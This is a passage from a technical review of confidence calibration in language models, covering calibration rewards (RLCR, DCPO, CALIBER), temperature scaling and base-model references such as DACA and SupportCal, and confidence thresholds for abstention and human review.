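| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, probability of answer tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, second model trained to predict errors | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
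| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence, but most of their improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while an RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still far too high for a system with a 95% threshold. The model also sometimes stated high confidence in several answers to the same question, even though only one could be right.

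### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues found that accuracy on AIME 2024 was 32.8% with RLCR, compared with 40.0% with GRPO. They explain this by a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration. A natural gradient step towards higher accuracy makes correct responses more likely, which changes average confidence in proportion to the covariance between confidence and correctness (scored 1 or 0). If confident responses are right more often, the covariance is positive and average confidence rises. But an overconfident model needs lower confidence to become calibrated, so the two gradients point in opposite directions.

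This argument assumes accuracy stays fixed when determining which change in confidence would improve calibration. But the same training step also raises accuracy, in proportion to the variance of correctness. Suppose half the responses have 90% confidence and are right 60% of the time, and the other half have 70% confidence and are right 40% of the time. The covariance of confidence and correctness is 0.01 and the variance of correctness is 0.25, so accuracy rises 25 times as fast as average confidence and the gap between them narrows. This calculation leaves out any growth in each response's confidence, which does happen with token probabilities. The falling ECE in Ma and colleagues' results fits this account better than a direct conflict between accuracy and calibration.

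Decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO) trains a response's reasoning and answer separately from its stated confidence. The reasoning and answer tokens get an advantage based only on correctness. The confidence tokens get an advantage based on how far the stated confidence is from a target, which is the average of the response's own correctness and the share of correct responses in its group.

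DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy on the five sets of math problems with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and about 0.14 for RLCR. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258.

In theory, the DCPO reward is flawed because it uses the absolute distance, which isn't a proper loss. In the 60/40 example, if a model always answers A, the responses in a group are either all right or all wrong, so the target is 1 for 60% of the questions and 0 for the rest. Since the model can't tell these questions apart, it gets the highest average reward by always stating 100% confidence, although its chance of being right is 60%. With the squared distance, the best confidence to state would be 60%.

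Wang and colleagues compared the methods again on Qwen3-8B, with eight sets of math problems and eight sets of general questions:

| Training | Math: accuracy | Math: ECE | Math: AUROC | General: ECE | General: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| SFT on confidence, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

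Here RLCR did not reduce accuracy, and DCPO had no clear advantage over it. Any conflict between accuracy and calibration therefore seems to depend on the training setup.

### A few favorite numbers

A calibration reward can reinforce only the confidence values that a model states. Wang and colleagues found that three chat models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and their stated values clustered at a few high numbers even when the answer was wrong.

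The formula for logit growth shows why training has trouble correcting overconfidence. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right, but states 95% in 98 responses out of 100 and 60% in the other two. Stating 60% receives 0.12 more reward on average, but the logit for "60%" rises at a rate of only 0.0024, about a thirteenth of what it would be if the model stated the two values equally often. In a sample of eight responses, there is only a 15% chance that any state 60%.

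The models' stated confidences still clustered at a few values after training. Three values made up 68% of all stated confidences on math problems after RLCR and 81% after DCPO. The RLCR model was 39 percentage points less accurate on MinervaMath, a set of hard science and math problems, than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

A model can lower its ECE without spreading out its confidence values, by moving the ones it reports most often closer to its average accuracy. This appears to have happened during training with RLCR, DCPO and a third method, CoCA, in which the model states its confidence before its answer. ECE fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.708–0.735 to 0.641–0.680.

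The final test results are less discouraging. On math, RLCR's AUROC rose from 0.719 before training to 0.824, though on MinervaMath it barely moved, from 0.608 to 0.616. The test results may be better than the training results because training kept only questions with both right and wrong responses in the group. This removed the very easy and very hard questions, where a model can rank its answers most easily.

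Wang and colleagues' remedy is a round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question, gave each response a target confidence, and trained on the same number of examples for each target value. For wrong responses, they trained the model only on the stated confidence, not on the reasoning. With SFT before RLCR, the three most common values made up 21% of stated confidences instead of 68%, and both ECE and AUROC improved, though ECE on general questions was still 0.182.

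Another problem, according to Finlay and colleagues, is that "confidence" means different things at different points in a response. Before reasoning, it can only be the chance that the model will solve the question, so the right target is the share of correct responses in the group. Afterwards, the model has a particular answer to judge, so the right target is whether that answer is correct. DCPO averages the two targets into one number. CALIBER has the model state its confidence at both points and trains each estimate on its own target. On math problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, CALIBER's ECE was about half that of the best method that uses a single confidence estimate.

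### What happens to the token probabilities?

Training stated confidence doesn't reward the model for spreading its probability over different answers. In the 60/40 example, RLCR still rewards A more than B, so the model that earns the most reward always answers A and states 60% confidence. Its stated confidence is calibrated, but its semantic confidence is 100%, just as under a plain correctness reward. DCPO makes this explicit, because its calibration reward doesn't apply to the answer tokens, though it can still affect them through shared weights.

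Reasoning adds to the problem. Damani and colleagues note that a model usually settles on an answer while it reasons, so it is almost certain of the answer's tokens when it writes them. Their RLVR model gave its answer tokens an average probability of about 99%, but only 63% of its answers were correct. These probabilities still had the best AUROC on HotpotQA, 0.72, so a system could have used them to rank answers there. On math problems, their AUROC was only 0.52.

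Wang and colleagues also report good results for "token probability" after RLCR, but they measured it on the digits of the stated confidence, so these results aren't evidence about the answer tokens. Damani and colleagues made a more relevant comparison, using weighted votes among several responses from the same RLCR model. Weighting the votes by stated confidence gave higher accuracy than weighting them by the responses' token probabilities, so stated confidence contained information that the token probabilities lacked.

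A reward must depend on the token probabilities to change them. Ma and colleagues tested one such method, CCGSPG, which adjusts GRPO's objective according to token-based confidence. That confidence had a higher AUROC than under GRPO (0.815 versus 0.749) and a lower ECE (0.231 versus 0.263), but accuracy was 2.8 points lower.

Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, rewarded token confidence without checking the answers. They generated ten responses to each question, ranked them by the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens in the answer, and trained the model to prefer the more confident responses. The effect on calibration was mixed. For Gemma 2 2B on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.161 to 0.051 with PPO but rose to 0.188 with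 DPO. On GSM8K, it hardly changed with PPO (0.122 to 0.125) and rose to 0.174 with DPO. The method can help when the most confident of several attempts tends to be right, but it reinforces the error when that attempt is wrong.

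## Can inflated confidence be corrected after training?

Training can damage a model's confidence in two ways. In a scale error, confidence is too high, but right answers still tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. In a ranking error, they no longer do. A small set of labeled questions is enough to correct most scale errors, at least for similar questions. No adjustment to the confidence scores alone can fix a ranking error, because the scores no longer help separate right answers from wrong ones. Most corrections made after training leave the model's answers unchanged, whereas early stopping and bounded margins act during training and can change them.

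### Temperature scaling

The standard correction is temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues called it the simplest and fastest method they tried, and often the most effective. It has four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers that the model did not see in training.
2. Run the model on them and save the logits.
3. Find the temperature T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss when it divides all these logits.
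4. Divide the logits by the same T on every later question.

*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes the third step as a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. At the best temperature, average entropy equals average loss on the labeled questions.

In the earlier example of a model that gives A 95% confidence and is right 90% of the time, the loss is lowest at T = 1.26, which lowers confidence to 91%. This is still slightly above 90% because the fit minimizes the loss over all three options rather than the gap between confidence and accuracy. A single temperature also can't correct a model that is overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another.

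### When a temperature changes the order of answers

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) works out when temperature scaling changes which of two answers has the higher confidence. For each option other than the top one, let the gap be the top logit minus that option's logit. The model's confidence is then

1/(1 + sum of e^(−gap/T) over the other options)

When a model chooses between two answers, a larger gap between their logits means higher confidence at every temperature, so changing the temperature never changes how its answers rank by confidence. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) rescaled the Yes and No logits of two language models that had judged whether one thing directly causes another. A higher temperature lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Gemma-31B, which was overconfident, but AUROC hardly changed for either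 model.

When a question has two options, an engineer can accept exactly the same answers by raising the confidence threshold as by applying temperature scaling. At T = 2.5, for example, an answer needs an original confidence of 99.94% to reach 95% after scaling. The benefit of scaling is that a confidence of 95% then corresponds to roughly 95% accuracy.

With three options, the order can change:

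| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 1.2, 0, −10 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The first answer leads each of its two alternatives by 2 logits. The second leads one alternative by only 1.2, and its other alternative is too far behind to matter. At low temperatures, confidence depends mostly on the closest alternative, so the first answer has higher confidence. Raising the temperature gives more weight to the number of close alternatives, and above about 1.15 the second answer has higher confidence.

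*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* concludes that temperature scaling changes the confidence ranking of a vanishingly small share of inputs, reasoning that two answers must have exactly equal confidence at the fitted temperature. But their confidences are equal at the temperature where the pair swaps order, which need not be the fitted temperature. A pair ends up in a different order if it swaps an odd number of times between a temperature of 1 and the fitted temperature, and the share of such pairs depends on the model and the data.

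*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) shows that changing the scale of the logits can make the same confidence score look better or worse at selecting answers, and that there is no natural scale to use. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) tunes the temperature for the best ranking on labeled data instead of the lowest loss. Another option is to rank answers by the gap between the two largest logits, because changing the temperature doesn't change that order.

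### Evidence that the ranking survives

Early evidence from Anthropic suggests that preference training can inflate confidence mainly by scaling up a model's logits. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that models were badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. If RLHF had only multiplied the logits by 2.5, it would have raised confidence in an answer to a two-option question from 80% to 97%, or from 60% to 73%. The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

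Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, measured the ranking directly. They gave 14 chat models multiple-choice questions from five datasets, in two phrasings, and used the probability of the chosen letter as confidence. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. These are the average results for half of them:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
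|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 0.635 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Across all 14 models, AUROC rose with accuracy (correlation 0.83), while calibration error had no clear relation to accuracy (−0.21). AUROC also depended on the dataset. It averaged only 0.579 on WinoGrande, which asks whom an ambiguous pronoun refers to, although the models were about as accurate there as on the other datasets.

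Plaut and colleagues also used just 20 labeled questions to choose a confidence threshold below which the models could abstain. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and an abstention scored zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions rose from 1.7 to 27.0, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2.

Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts information about uncertainty but does not erase it. Their results for the stronger models support the claim that some of this information survives. But they tested no base models, so the results can't show how much fine-tuning worsened the ranking of answers by confidence. The loss could be large, since one model that gets two thirds of its answers right has an AUROC of 0.60.

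### When the ranking itself gets worse

Other comparisons do show a loss in AUROC. Huang and colleagues found a large one for semantic entropy, and Ma and colleagues found a smaller one for token probability after reinforcement learning.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) separates damage to calibration from damage to ranking in recursive self-training, in which a model trains on its own outputs for several rounds. After five rounds of standard training, calibration had drifted by 0.049, and average precision, a measure of ranking, had fallen from 0.782 to 0.741. Three remedies kept the model calibrated: an entropy bonus, a single pass through the data, and a loss that skips tokens the model already predicts with high confidence. None of them raised AUROC, another measure of ranking, significantly above the 0.704 of standard training, although a single pass preserved average precision.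 Focal loss raised AUROC to 0.742, and so did training on two samples per prompt. With only three random seeds, the researchers could not tell whether focal loss did more than training less would have.

A model can become more confident in its wrong answers without getting worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two coding models. Tuning made both more certain about programs that failed their tests. The researchers found no systematic change in OpenCoder's ranking. DeepSeek-Coder's ranking did change, but the base model's was already poor. The base model had an AUROC of 0.44, so it tended to be more certain about programs that failed than about ones that passed.

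Rescaling confidence cannot restore a lost ranking of right answers above wrong ones. If a right answer and a wrong answer have the same confidence, any formula applied to that confidence gives both the same result. If the wrong answer has higher confidence, any increasing formula keeps it higher. For example, the model that Damani and colleagues trained with a correctness reward stated 100% confidence in nearly every answer and got 63% right. Replacing 100% with 63% would bring the ECE close to zero, but AUROC would stay at 0.50. With more than two options, temperature scaling can draw on information in the other logits, but it can't add information they lack.

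A low expected calibration error (ECE) after correction is weak evidence that a confidence score is useful. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested confidence scores for models that describe the internal states of other models. After the researchers fitted a correction to half of the data, nearly every score had a low ECE on the rest, even scores that had been higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The low ECE came from the labels used to fit the correction. The scores still differed in AUROC, which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones.

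Some corrections make the ranking of answers by confidence worse. Histogram binning replaces each confidence score with the accuracy of its bin, so all the answers in a bin are tied. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that this lowered AUROC.

Adjusting the temperature also doesn't reliably correct the confidence that a model expresses in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that even at the maximum temperature, language models were more likely to use phrases that signal certainty than phrases that signal doubt. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) argues that sampling at a higher temperature cannot repair calibration if almost all of the probability has collapsed onto one answer, though the researchers decided against a full test, which would have required 685,000 new answers for each temperature.

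### The base model as a reference

Temperature scaling needs labeled questions, which are expensive to produce in fields such as medicine. Since pretraining usually leaves a model well calibrated, the base model can take the place of the labels. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the same unlabeled questions to a base model and a chat model. They then look for the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

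Fitting the chat model's temperature to the base model's confidence goes wrong when the two models prefer different answers. Suppose the base model gives A 60% and B 40%, while the chat model prefers B. Raising the temperature lowers the chat model's probability for B towards 50% but never below it, so the fit keeps improving as the temperature goes to infinity. With many such questions, the fitted temperature is too high and the chat model becomes underconfident. Luo, Wang and colleagues propose disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), which fits the temperature using only the questions on which the two models agree.

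For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on MMLU's exam questions, DACA reduced the ECE from 0.237 to 0.086. Ordinary temperature scaling with labels reached 0.097, but it had few labeled questions for each subject. The reference can be a base model other than the chat model's own. With the base version of Gemma-3-12B as the reference, DACA reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

The researchers also applied DACA to three successive versions of Llama-3.1-8B from the research institute Ai2, presumably the Tülu 3 models that Huang and colleagues tracked. The results on medical questions were:

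| Training so far | ECE before correction | ECE after DACA |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 0.149 | 0.046 |
| SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO) | 0.251 | 0.054 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.252 | 0.060 |

DPO raised the ECE by 0.10, and changing the temperature removed almost all of that increase. On these questions, most of the miscalibration that DPO added was therefore a scale error.

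DACA assumes that when the base model and the chat model give the same answer, the base model's confidence is a good estimate of the chat model's accuracy. But an answer is more likely to be right when both models give it. Suppose the base model answers 100 questions at 70% confidence and gets 70 right. The chat model agrees on 80 of them, and 65 of those answers, or 81%, are right. A temperature that gives the chat model 70% confidence on these 80 questions makes it underconfident. If the chat model gets only half of the other 20 right, the same temperature may leave it overconfident on those.

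Luo, Wang and colleagues also report that after DACA, accuracy among accepted answers was higher at every confidence threshold they tried. This doesn't show that the model got better at selecting answers, because with a higher temperature fewer answers clear each threshold, and accuracy among those can rise even if the answers' ranking by confidence stays the same.

Leaving out all disagreements discards a lot of data. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the typical chat model disagreed with its base model on 29% of medical questions and 47% of math questions. Their method keeps these questions but gives them less weight. The weight is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the base model's probability for the chat model's answer, divided by its probability for its own top answer. The second is the average of the same ratio over several other base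 models. If the base model gives its top answer 50% and the chat model's answer 40%, the first number is 0.8. If the ratio averages 0.6 across the other models, the question gets a weight of 0.48.

The average ECEs were:

| Method | Medical questions, 12 models | Math questions, 7 models |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.319 | 0.264 |
| Averaging over different orders of the options | 0.180 | 0.075 |
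| DACA | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| SupportCal | 0.051 | 0.057 |

SupportCal improved on DACA for every model on the medical questions, though usually by a small amount. For Yi-1.5-34B, averaging over different orders of the options worked better on these questions, with an ECE of 0.046 compared with 0.103 for SupportCal. The comparison doesn't include temperature scaling with labels, so it doesn't show how much labels would still help.

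Luo, Lin and colleagues also work out when a finite best temperature exists. For each question, they subtract the plain average of the chat model's logits from the average weighted by the base model's probabilities. The best temperature is finite if and only if the weighted average of this difference over all questions is positive. This corrects the DACA paper's claim that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the chat model's answer a probability below 1/k, where k is the number of options. The claim is true for two options but not always for four. For example, if the chat model's logits are 3, 2.9, 0 and 0, and the base model's probabilities are 20%, 78%, 1% and 1%, the base model gives the chat model's answer a probability below 1/4. But the weighted average of the logits is 2.86 and the plain average is 1.48, so the best temperature is finite.

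Both methods rely on a well-calibrated base model. SupportCal also needs a fixed list of answers and has not been extended to free-form text. DACA handles open-ended questions by asking both models whether an answer is correct and comparing their probabilities for "Yes" and "No".

### A change of subject

A fitted temperature reflects how overconfident a model is on one kind of question, so it may not work when conditions change. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) fitted a temperature of 0.5 on clean images, where the model was underconfident, and applied it to degraded ones. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean images and from 0.107 to 0.002 on mildly compressed ones, but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light.

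These figures are close to what a constant confidence of 90% would produce. A temperature of 0.5 raises 90% to 98.8%, which is almost perfectly calibrated if the model gets 99% of its answers right, but even worse calibrated than 90% if it gets 25% right. The system could not have used a constant score to detect that conditions had become dark.

One response is to learn a correction that adapts to its input. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small add-on that predicts a separate temperature for each token. They report that it improved the calibration of RLHF models by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. Because the temperature varies, the correction can change how answers rank by confidence, even when there are only two options.

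*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents calibration for large models via bilevel optimization (CALM), a method that changes the model itself. CALM gives every token in the vocabulary its own scale and shift. An inner step uses these scales and shifts to train the model on example answers with the cross-entropy loss. An outer step adjusts the scales and shifts to make the model's predictions on held-out questions as uncertain as possible. The outer step needs no labels, but it assumes that the model is overconfident.

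They tested four chat models on multiple-choice questions. In one setting, the data for the correction came from Alpaca's general instructions. In the other, they came from the same multiple-choice collection as the test. The table gives the ECE:

| Model | No correction | Temperature, Alpaca | CALM, Alpaca | Temperature, same source | CALM, same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
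| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

Plain temperature scaling beat CALM on all four models when the temperature was fitted on data from the same source. When it was fitted on Alpaca, temperature scaling did worse than no correction on two models and worse than CALM on three. But CALM also changed the models' answers, and Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Results for Mistral and Llama varied considerably between training runs. The outer objective has no term for accuracy, so the researchers rely on the inner step to keep the model's confidence from falling too far.

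A learned confidence estimate can also become worse at ranking questions the model will get right above those it will get wrong when the subject is new. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model with 52 billion parameters to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. When they trained it on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.69 on programming tasks and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. When they added those tasks to the training data, the last two figures rose to 0.88 and 0.85. The more varied training also raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.75 on grade-school math problems, which it did not include.

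### A change in the model

Further training can also make a correction out of date. In the Ai2 models above, a temperature that suited the SFT version would probably have left the DPO version overconfident. Training also changes what the model knows, which is harder to notice. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues tested how well confidence tracks the model's changing knowledge across the pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Marin.

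Between the 40% mark and the end of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B went from wrong to right on 527 of 4,960 trivia questions and from right to wrong on 226. These 753 questions form a "contrast set". A question's general difficulty can't explain why one checkpoint answers it correctly and another doesn't, so a useful confidence score has to change along with the model's knowledge.

They compared semantic confidence with a LoRA adapter that they trained to state the model's confidence. One adapter trained on checkpoints from the first 30% of pretraining, and another on the later checkpoints used in the test. For OLMo 3 7B on trivia, the AUROCs were:

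| Source of confidence | All questions | Questions whose correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic confidence from an early checkpoint, reused | 0.832 | 0.500 |
| Semantic confidence, measured anew | 0.884 | 0.733 |
| The same, with a correction fitted on early checkpoints | 0.884 | 0.734 |
| Adapter trained on early checkpoints | 0.880 | 0.748 |
| Adapter trained on later checkpoints | 0.890 | 0.795 |

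A test on all questions can mislead, as the first row shows. The old confidence scores still ranked the new model's answers fairly well overall, because most answers stayed right or stayed wrong. But they did no better than chance on questions where the answer had switched between right and wrong. The correction in the third row reduced expected calibration error (ECE) across all questions from 0.069 to below 0.02, but made no real difference on those questions.

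Part of the difficulty is that the questions are close to the limit of what the model knows. Even the adapter trained on the later checkpoints gave the correct checkpoint higher confidence only about 69% of the time, counting gains and losses of knowledge equally. The fair measure of aging is the difference between the two adapters. This difference was modest for OLMo 3 7B but larger for OLMo 3 32B, where AUROC on the changed questions was 0.688 with the early adapter and 0.827 with the later one.

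Two adapters that perform similarly on one checkpoint can perform differently on another. In a separate test, an adapter trained at 10% of pretraining and one trained at the end had AUROCs of 0.870 and 0.885 on the final model. On the 10% checkpoint, their AUROCs were 0.860 and 0.671. Wang and colleagues suggest that features from early in training tend to persist, while an adapter trained late can rely on features that did not exist earlier.

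Training one adapter on several checkpoints at once made it more durable, raising AUROC on the changed questions from 0.642 to 0.806 for Marin 8B. But on biomedical questions rather than trivia, the advantage of training on the later checkpoints largely disappeared, and both adapters performed poorly.

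## Can confidence decide when a model should abstain or a person should step in?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics sends an injury report to a person when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. If confidence is calibrated, the best threshold follows from two costs. Suppose that a check by a person costs 1 and an error that nobody catches costs 20. Accepting an answer that has a probability p of being right then has an expected cost of

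20 × (1 − p)

A check costs 1 whatever p is, so it is worthwhile when p is below 0.95. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a check to the cost of an error. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. The rule also covers abstention if the cost of leaving a question unanswered replaces the cost of a check.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer always finds the error. A reviewer who finds only half the errors saves 10 × (1 − p) on average, so a check is worthwhile only when p is below 0.90.

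### Doubling the logits

Now suppose that further training doubles every logit in a task with two options. The model's answers stay the same, but the odds it assigns to them are squared. A 95% confidence threshold requires odds of 19 to 1, so an answer now passes if its original odds were at least √19, or 4.36, to 1, which is a confidence of 81.3%.

| Chance of being right | Confidence after doubling | Decision at a 95% threshold | Expected cost |
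|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.1% | Check | 1.0 |
| 81.3% | 95.0% | Accept | 3.7 |
| 85% | 97.0% | Accept | 3.0 |
| 90% | 98.8% | Accept | 2.0 |
| 95% | 99.7% | Accept | 1.0 |

With the original logits, no answer had an expected loss above 1. After the logits doubled, answers that barely pass the threshold have an expected loss of 3.7 each. A threshold of 99.7% would restore the old decisions, but the engineers would have to know that the logits had doubled.

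Preference training can have a milder effect of this kind. Moon compared checkpoints before and after preference training in four families of small open models. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. After temperature scaling, calibration error and AUROC were nearly the same at both stages, so most of the change was a scale error.

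### Error against the share answered

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough, and its coverage is the share of questions it answers. To compare confidence scores without deciding how bad a wrong answer is relative to an abstention, researchers sort the answers by confidence and plot the error rate among accepted answers against coverage. If the score is useful, the error rate falls as coverage shrinks.

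Doubling the logits in a two-option task doesn't change the curve of accuracy against coverage, because the answers stay in the same order of confidence. If the confidence threshold is fixed, the system moves along the curve, answering more questions and making more errors. A ranking error changes the curve itself, and then no threshold can restore the old combination of coverage and accuracy.

Moon's results for 12 checkpoints on 500 short factual questions give four points on such a curve. The confidence score was the probability the model gave to its own answer being correct, recalibrated with labels from the same set of questions.

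| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | about 53% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 11% |

These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters and can answer few of the questions correctly. At the strictest threshold, a person would still have to handle 96% of the questions.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers could also train a model to abstain on its own, but most benchmarks discourage this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so abstaining is never the best choice. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

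They propose to state a confidence target t in the question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. In the injury example, t is 0.95 and the penalty is 19. That matches the original costs because, compared with checking, accepting a right answer saves 1 and accepting a wrong one loses 19.

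Calibration alone doesn't stop a model from guessing. A base model that hasn't learned someone's birthday can be perfectly calibrated by spreading its probability over the whole year, but any date it produces will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They also conclude that a model that never makes errors must be miscalibrated. But this applies to the probabilities with which a model generates text, and a system can leave those unchanged and still abstain whenever its best answer has low confidence.

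A later version of the paper, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), tests how the scoring rule affects the case for a simple safeguard. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, four leading models of late 2025 answered the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. With the safeguard, each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. The shares below follow from the paper's scores with penalties of 0 and 1:

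| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard | Abstained with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares about an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. But with a penalty of 1 point per error, it raised every model's score, including GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. The table is a weak basis for ranking the models because the researchers used default settings and did not equalize costs. Successors to these models have also been released since then.

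The experiment shows which scoring rule favors the safeguard, but it doesn't test whether developers would train more cautious models if leaderboards changed. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence target, so a model that abstains well when given one may not do so in ordinary use.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the four leading models abstained more often at higher thresholds, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

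Abstaining more often doesn't show that a model is using the threshold. Moon gave the 12 small checkpoints the same kind of rule and, in some runs, added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 0.75, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points with the line, and by 5.5 points without it. The worst checkpoint made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one.

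One possible reason is that the models lack an estimate of how likely their answers are to be right. To test this, Moon put that probability in the prompt, along with the model's own answer, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means the threshold has no effect and 1 means the model follows it exactly, the checkpoints averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold changed their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

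Other tests had similar results. According to Moon's summary, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models abstained about as often whatever the stated penalty, although applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved their scores. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that large models responded more to the threshold, but GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

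An external program that compares confidence with the threshold at least applies the threshold consistently. In Moon's experiment, such a program scored higher than the models' own decisions at a threshold of 0.5, mostly because it answered more questions. But it needs suitable labels for recalibrating confidence. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions (TriviaQA) and applied the result to another with many obscure subjects (PopQA), the program answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than if it had abstained on all of them.

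### Training a model to use the threshold

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But a fixed reward sets a single confidence threshold for abstaining, and a hospital needs a different threshold from a quiz app.

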